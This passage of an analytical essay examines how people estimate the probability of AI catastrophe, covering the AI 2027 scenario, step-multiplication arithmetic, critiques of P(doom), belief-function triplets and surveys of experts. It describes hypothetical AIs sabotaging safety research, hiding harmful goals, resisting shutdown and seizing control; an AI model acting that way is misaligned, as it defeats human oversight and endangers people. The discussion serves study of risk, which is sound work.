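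LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that imagining a scenario raised its perceived probability more for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and more for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. More detail made the effect larger. These findings are awkward for people who write about AI catastrophe, because they describe an enormous change in detail and many of their readers are open-minded specialists. However, LeCompte says there is limited evidence that imagining scenarios reduces accuracy, and forecasting Quebec's future is very different from forecasting superhuman machines.

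People who resist vivid stories can still judge risks badly. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts committed to a general theory of history were more likely to reject the idea that events the theory explained had nearly turned out differently. Similarly, someone convinced that new technologies always disappoint might dismiss a sound warning as easily as a far-fetched one.

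### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that learn to automate coding, then AI research, and become far better than people at every mental task within about a year. China steals the leading American company's model, which narrows the American lead. The company then finds signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race with China continues, and by 2030 the AIs control almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down a little and succeeds in making its AIs safe.

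"AI 2027" calls its scenario a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, but also describes the scenario as only one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, but that their median estimates were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

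Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, told AXRP that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to predict the most important developments correctly, but had to choose many specifics they knew were improbable. For example, they gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals the AIs acquire in the story. Lifland argued that the details were worth including because they gave critics something definite to dispute and made the team think the process through. He also said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That helps someone who wants attention, but unworried observers would say it also makes readers too alarmed.

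The scenario's most dramatic detail, the biological weapon, may be its least representative. Lifland thought a takeover was "overdetermined" once everyone relied on AIs with the wrong goals, so it did not depend on one particular weapon. But he put the probability that such AIs would kill everyone below 50%, and said many of his co-authors had been close to 50%. He thought keeping people alive would require very little of the AIs. A reader who remembers the weapon could easily end up thinking human extinction is more likely than Lifland does.

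He also pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step can make a story too calm. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the more likely outcome will describe two years without one, though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have contained more surprises, but he knew that critics would single out each one as far-fetched.

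In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal objected that AI 2027 presented a short story as a forecast with rigorous modelling behind it. The scenario came with several research supplements and a computer model of when AI would reach certain milestones. Titotal found mistakes in the model, and Lifland and his colleagues corrected some of them. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that titotal had made good points about the model, but he rejected nearly all of the arguments against attempting such a forecast. The corrections did not address the broader worry that pages of calculations can make the whole story seem well supported, including the parts about AIs' goals.

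Scott Alexander, another co-author, defended the format by citing Kokotajlo's record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he described "What 2026 Looks Like", a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo had published in 2021, and said it had been almost entirely right. He listed a few misses, including that American restrictions on chip exports to China came in 2022, not in 2024 as predicted, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. This is evidence that a detailed scenario can turn out largely correct. But people read Kokotajlo's next scenario partly because this one succeeded, and few remember the equally detailed forecasts from 2021 that failed.

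### What has happened to the scenario since

Many critics of *AI 2027* focused on its dates, and for a while the authors seemed to accept the criticism. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, and he later moved it to 2030. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%.

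Then their estimates began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI coding agents had improved faster than the three had expected. In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

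The objection that *AI 2027* moved too fast is therefore much weaker now. In January Murray could say that people were moving their dates later, but ten months later the *AI 2027* team had moved its own dates earlier again.

One of Lifland's adjustments shows how hard it is to correct for missing information. The original model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 for his own forecast because the model might have left out important factors. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) recorded that he was glad he had made this adjustment. By November he expected AI to pass a more demanding test in 2027. If he is right, the model's date was already too late, and his adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

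Some of the scenario's political details have done worse than its technical ones. The August update lists "China Wakes Up", a chapter in which the Chinese government brings its AI projects together, as not yet having happened. The biggest error was about public concern, because an opinion poll had not shown the predicted increase in concern about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* had already noted that the poll was hard to move, with climate change at only 1% in a recent month.

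A detailed story will probably contain errors of this kind even if its broad outline is roughly right, so they don't undermine the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. By the same reasoning, rapid progress in coding is only weak evidence for the later parts of the story, in which AIs acquire harmful goals, hide them, and gain enough power that nobody can stop them. Readers who see the early parts come true may become more confident in the later ones than the evidence justifies.

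### Six steps at 80% each

Sceptics often divide an AI catastrophe into a series of steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose it can happen only if developers build a superhuman AI, it acquires goals they did not intend, they fail to notice, people give it wide powers, it tries to take control, and nobody manages to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is

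0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 26%

If a story has six steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a one in four chance of happening. A listener who finds each step believable may think the ending is about 80% likely. The result is very sensitive to the figures. At 90% per step the total is 53%, and at 50% it is less than 2%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step separately, which makes the answer too low if the same conditions make all the steps more likely. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI carelessly or carefully, and that each of six steps has a 98% chance in a careless world and a 62% chance in a careful one. Each step has an 80% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 26%. But the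 chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.98^6 + 0.5 × 0.62^6, or about 47%. If the six steps always happened together, it would be 80%.

Some connections between steps reduce the risk instead. If someone catches an AI sabotaging research, the company or the government may become alarmed and restrict it, so one step makes the next less likely. *AI 2027* describes such a case, in which an employee leaks the warning signs to a newspaper and the committee meets to vote. Multiplying the probabilities therefore requires judging whether early trouble would make people more careful or competition would keep them going.

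The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary. The biological weapon in *AI 2027* is not necessary, because an AI with that much control could presumably find another method. If a story contains 20 independent optional details, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all of them come true is about one in a million. Critics would be right that the story will not happen as written, but they would learn almost nothing from this about the risk of AI takeover. If two independent chains of events each have a 26% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 45%, although real chains, like the routes discussed earlier, may not be independent.

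Dividing an event into more steps can also make it look less likely than it is. If someone splits each of the six steps in two and still gives every step 80%, the overall probability falls from 26% to about 7%, although the event has not changed. To keep it at 26%, each of the 12 steps would need a probability of about 89%. People may hesitate to give such high figures repeatedly, especially if they already consider 80% generous.

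In August 2015, the American election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result cannot prove that 2% was too low, but the method made it easy to miss how the stages were connected. A candidate who survives the first three has probably shown strengths that will help him through the rest.

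Concentrating on a dramatic version of an event can also lower an estimate of its probability. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* reports that forecasting agents running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 pictured the most extreme form of an event, correctly judged it unlikely, and then gave the same low probability to the event in any form. One agent gave a 15% chance to an American strike inside Venezuela, largely because it was thinking of a serious attack, but a single drone strike on an empty dock was enough to make the answer yes.

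A worried observer can use the same arithmetic to make safety look unlikely. Suppose AI will turn out well only if developers spot the danger, understand it, have time to fix it, choose to use that time, find a method that works and persuade their competitors to adopt it. At 80% each, the chance of a good outcome is also 26%. If every outcome is either good or catastrophic, the two calculations cannot both be right, because their probabilities add up to only 52%. Which outcome looks improbable therefore depends largely on which one is divided into steps.

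## The view that a single probability hides what is unknown

Worried observers who add up many routes to disaster and unworried observers who multiply a long series of steps both end with a single figure. People who discuss AI risk call this figure P(doom), the probability that someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating it. Some critics therefore think that a person who says 20% and a person who says 0.1% make the same mistake. Each has turned a little evidence into a number that looks complete, and a listener cannot tell from the number how little evidence there was.

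A probability can look precise even when no independent evidence supports it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models a survey question about this risk. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models probably agreed because they had learned from many of the same human writings, including published surveys. Someone who got 10% from each of five models could easily mistake their agreement for knowledge of the risk.

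### The case against using these numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to people making such forecasts as an academic exercise. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability can supply one only if it comes from past cases, a reliable theory or a forecaster with proven skill.

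Car insurers can estimate risk well from past accidents among similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Progress since they wrote in July 2024 has made superintelligent AI look more achievable, but it provides much less evidence about whether people would lose control of it.

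A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has witnessed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it does not help to predict whether people could control such an AI.

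That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament and found speculation that anyone could have produced. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is nearly useless for judging whether to trust their very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events range evenly from impossible to certain, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and even then their scores barely differ. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better under a common logarithmic scoring rule,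 and about a trillion under the Brier score.

Their conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks goes too far, because the calculation assumes a broad mixture of questions. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million chances, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. A test made up entirely of rare events would therefore reveal the habit fairly quickly. But nobody has 300 comparable cases for AI, and skill at judging the risk of rare floods may not carry over to judging the risk from superintelligence.

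Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction, and in some circles a high P(doom) is a sign of commitment. They add that scoring rules encourage high answers, since under the logarithmic rule a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the answer that the rule encourages is the one needed to calculate expected losses. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she gets the best expected score by stating the average, 5.05%, which may seem high to someone who would have picked a figure such as 1%.

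They admit that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but deliberately leave them out. They argue that advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions, so the burden of proof falls on those advocates. A reader who wants to know how large the risk is therefore hears only one side, though the rule may be fair in a political debate. The experiments with one-sided legal arguments suggest that this will sway her even if she knows the other side is missing.

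### Why an unreliable estimate is no reason for calm

If nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, nobody can confidently say that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies must make sense if the risk is negligible but need not if it is high. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk does not follow from the poor quality of the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend it in a later essay.

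Scott Alexander, the *AI 2027* co-author, had made a similar objection to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander objects to the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

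The base rate depends on which comparison is used. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and he thinks Cowen never gave one.

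Alexander's own default, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, is also open to question, although for AI he arrived at 33% after much thought. He rightly refuses to list a hundred possible futures and give each 1%, but 50% comes from the same method with a list of two. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes an investor who gives equal weight to every economic scenario on her list. When she splits one scenario into two, one with life on Mars and one without, a different stock looks best, although life on Mars affects none of the payoffs.

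In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues, without relying on a default figure, that some spending on preventing global catastrophes is clearly worthwhile unless people can be extremely confident that they won't happen, perhaps putting the probability below one in a million. In the later *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), he complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk seldom explain whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. His argument is a good case for funding research, but it is much less useful for choosing between a modest research budget and a halt to AI development.

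Officials also have to act before anyone can give them a reliable probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that doing nothing is one of the options. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which regards P(doom) as a claim that nothing could correct, replies that institutions often manage without a probability. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can fund several approaches at once, begin with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would justify doing more.

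This advice is sensible, but it does not entirely remove the need for a number. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion to remove a risk of $10 trillion in damage. If it cares only about average losses, it is acting as though the probability of that damage were below 1 in 10,000, even if no one has stated a probability.

### A die with three unseen faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to keep giving numbers, but to give more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) begins with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Each of the other three could have a star or be blank.

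Suppose a player can see three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on the next roll to a degree of 1/6, because the player knows of only one star. A star remains possible to a degree of 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. If asked how likely a star is, the player might say 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one.

All three answers are correct, but they differ in how they count the hidden faces. The lowest chance the facts permit is 1/6, if none of the hidden faces is a star, and the highest is 4/6, if they all are. The answer 1/3 is based on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, so it would be too low if someone had turned the die to show mostly blanks. A player who thought each hidden face was equally likely to be a star or a blank would expect one and a half more stars, and would say 2.5/6,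 or about 42%.

The lower and upper figures have technical names, which come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn writes an expert's view of an AI catastrophe as a triplet, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. Here *C* is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and *I* is ignorance:

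*C* + *N* + *I* = 1

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The player's ignorance is the gap between a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6. If he turned over the hidden faces, both figures would equal the ordinary probability.

Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies a Belief of 80% in his guilt. The remaining 20% is ignorance rather than Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still name the right man.

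### Two meanings of a 25% risk

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and compares the evidence on the two sides:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Under this rule, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.25 might hold the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. That would mean she thinks she knows everything relevant and the outcome is a matter of chance. But she might instead hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 / 0.004 is also 0.25. In that case she has almost no evidence either way, and the little she has is three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears "25%" cannot tell which triplet she holds.

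The result depends on the rule for converting triplets into probabilities. *The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) describes several rules, including the one Lohn uses and another that divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the equal split gives *C* + *I*/2. The table compares the rules.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, leaving out ignorance | Probability, splitting ignorance equally |
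|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

With the equal split, the expert who knows almost nothing has a probability close to 50%, so the two triplets no longer match. Lohn's rule also has an odd consequence, shown in the last row. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25%" may mean that they have moderate evidence for catastrophe and none against it, but his rule converts that view into a probability of 100%. The triplet describes the evidence clearly, but neither conversion is obviously right when most of the triplet is ignorance.

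### Limits of the method and the Bayesian objection

Experts may find it as hard to state their ignorance as to state a probability, and they have had less practice at it. Lohn concedes that both are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". He thinks Belief could be easier to judge in some cases, just as it can be easier to assess a witness's reliability than the truth of her story. But his main aim is clearer communication, and he doesn't claim the new numbers will be more accurate.

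Single probabilities also cause trouble when several experts' estimates are combined. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, there are two independent pieces of evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%.

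Those lower figures come from multiplying the experts' assessments. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives about 17%. He admits that no rule is always best and that some can produce paradoxical results.

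Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4%, the same answer Bayes' theorem would give if both experts had started from an even chance. Each would then have found evidence against catastrophe, and combining that evidence lowers the probability further. If they had started from 1%, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at about 81%. A Bayesian, who treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them with that theorem, has to state the starting point, which someone using Dempster's rule can overlook. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, goes further and argues that the theory is inconsistent, because it cannot both treat ordinary probabilities as a special case of Belief and use Dempster's rule to combine separate bodies of evidence.

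Bayesians also object that people who have to act need a single probability. According to *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017), Belief is the highest price that someone would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens. The player with the die would therefore pay up to 17 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a star comes up, sell such a ticket for no less than 67 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. A government considering whether to allow a powerful AI system cannot avoid choosing in this way, because delay is also a decision. Denœux reviews rules for choosing without a single probability. Some are based only on the worst outcome, some only on the best, and some on a weighted mixture of the two, and they often lead to different actions.

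In *Decision under Uncertainty* (2013), Philippe Smets, who favoured splitting ignorance equally, asked why people who must turn Belief into probability before they act should not use probability from the start. Part of his answer is that the two methods can give different results when new information arrives. In the die example, if all six faces were visible and two had stars, the chance of a star would be 1/3, and no further inspection could change it. If three faces are hidden, the player may also say 1/3, but seeing one more star would raise his estimate to 1/2.

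A Bayesian can also represent this difference by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible risk levels. Lohn replies that people usually cannot justify the shape of such a distribution. Both methods also require people to decide what they are uncertain about. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that any estimate of AI doom also suffers from uncertainty about which options and states of the world there are. An expert who has never thought of a safeguard can account for it in her triplet only by guessing that her ignorance is large.

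### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

A different proposal keeps probability and adds to it what the original calculation left out. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then:

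P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if there is one. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

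Some evidence supports the 1 in 1,000 figure. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

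Much less evidence supports the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, changing this figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total to 1 in 10,000, while changing it to one in a million lowers the total to 2 in a billion. The total therefore varies by a factor of 50,000 depending on a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate. The formula still relies on the guess, but makes it explicit so that others can challenge it.

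Before an American particle collider called RHIC began operating, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the planets and stars around us. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is far larger than the calculated risk.

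The original argument did overlook something important. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was evidence subject to a selection effect. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone there to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the omission had not hidden a large danger.

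According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Such a small number is of little use to a decision-maker because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater. Mangano's safety analysis with Steven Giddings is more valuable. They argue that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if they were stable and neutral, the existence of long-lived stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument offers some protection if the earlier ones fail, although they still thought the collider needed further study.

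Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Doubt raises a one-in-a-billion estimate because almost any alternative is higher, and by the same reasoning it would lower an estimate close to 100%.

Estimates of the risk from AI are seldom as low as one in a billion, and the arguments for them are far less secure than those of physicists, so allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower them. Suppose a worried observer's argument implies a 30% risk and an unworried observer's implies 0.1%. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that their own argument is flawed, and would estimate the risk at 5% without it. The worried observer's total is (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4), or 20%, and the unworried observer's is about 2%. Their estimates were 300 times apart and are now about 10 times apart. In practice they would probably also disagree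 about the 5% figure, which the formula does not determine.

Some AI researchers have begun to estimate how much confidence a particular safety argument deserves. Developers may present a safety case, a structured argument for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to attach a probability to such a claim, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most. One kind of harm from one system is easier to assess than the risk of extinction, because people can test at least some of the premises.

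### What a decision-maker could do with each answer

Imagine an official who can pay $1 billion for a programme that would prevent an AI disaster costing $100 billion. If she cares only about average losses, the programme is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends working out such thresholds before making any estimate. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, she can decide without settling which estimate is right.

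If an adviser gives her a single probability of 25%, the decision is easy. The expected loss is $25 billion, so she should pay. But she won't know from that figure whether another month of research would change it much.

Her decision is harder if an adviser gives her the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Belief is below her threshold and Plausibility is far above it, so the average loss could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $99.7 billion. She should pay if she wants to guard against the worst case, but not if she acts only on positive evidence. The triplet doesn't settle how cautious she should be. But it does show that there is much left to learn, so if the programme can wait, it may be better to pay for a cheaper investigation first. With [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves nothing unknown, an investigation would waste money.

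Ord and his colleagues' method is most useful when she receives a reassuring report. If the report's calculated risk is one in a million and she thinks there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, she can reject the programme only if the risk without that argument is below about 10%. She can ask other experts to estimate that risk, or commission a second analysis that does not share the report's assumptions.

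Narayanan and Kapoor would advise her to look for measures that are worth their cost whatever the probability of catastrophe, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks. If such measures are enough, she doesn't need to estimate that probability. If the only effective measure is expensive and has no other benefit, she will still have to judge the risk.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then agree on the evidence for a catastrophe, and could argue instead about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown to both groups.

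## Whether worried and unworried observers have different information

If "what you see is all there is" explains why some people expect an AI catastrophe and others don't, the two groups should know different things, and their estimates should move closer together once they share what they know. Surveys have found some differences in knowledge, but sharing information has had little effect on the estimates of people who had already thought hard about the subject.

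### What each side had heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety research. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals. A system that designs medicines and a system that trades shares would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Both might therefore try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody asked them to.

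The least worried experts knew the safety terms least well. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The most worried experts knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well, so each group knew less about the other's stronger subject, as we would expect from WYSIATI.

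In the abstract, Field overstates the gap by writing that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the share is higher if anyone in the 63% had too.

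Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. About half of the experts thought that drives such as self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, so some of them had accepted much of the argument without knowing its name. And 43% knew at most the name of "empirical risk minimisation", though many of them presumably used it in their work. It means training a system to reduce its average error on a set of examples, as most machine-learning systems do.

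The link between knowledge and worry was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, perhaps those with the strongest opinions. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven. They were well read and very worried, and even a group that small could account for a good part of such a weak correlation.

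The correlation also doesn't show that reading about AI safety makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about it. Field tried to isolate the effect of reading by giving each expert one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a significant effect on opinions, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 20 for each passage, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

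### A talk that moved newcomers most

An hour-long event at Harvard had a clearer effect than Field's short passages. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. The event ended with questions from the audience.

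In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Audience members chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and those who had known least about the subject changed their answers most.

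| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people judge from what they can see, because a new argument changes someone's view most when they have heard few others. But the experiments with one-sided evidence also give us reason to expect it. Kestin raised objections, but the guest, the book and the opening talk were all on one side. The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Similarly, people who read half the arguments about the fictional school were more confident than those who read them all. An unworried speaker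 might have moved the same newcomers just as far the other way, but nobody held such an event for comparison.

Before the talk, how much people knew was not significantly related to how worried they were. That fits badly with Field's results, though this audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so its least informed members were hardly typical of the uninformed. The study also calls for caution because Soares was both the speaker and an author, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little. The fall among experts came from two people.

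### Eight weeks of argument

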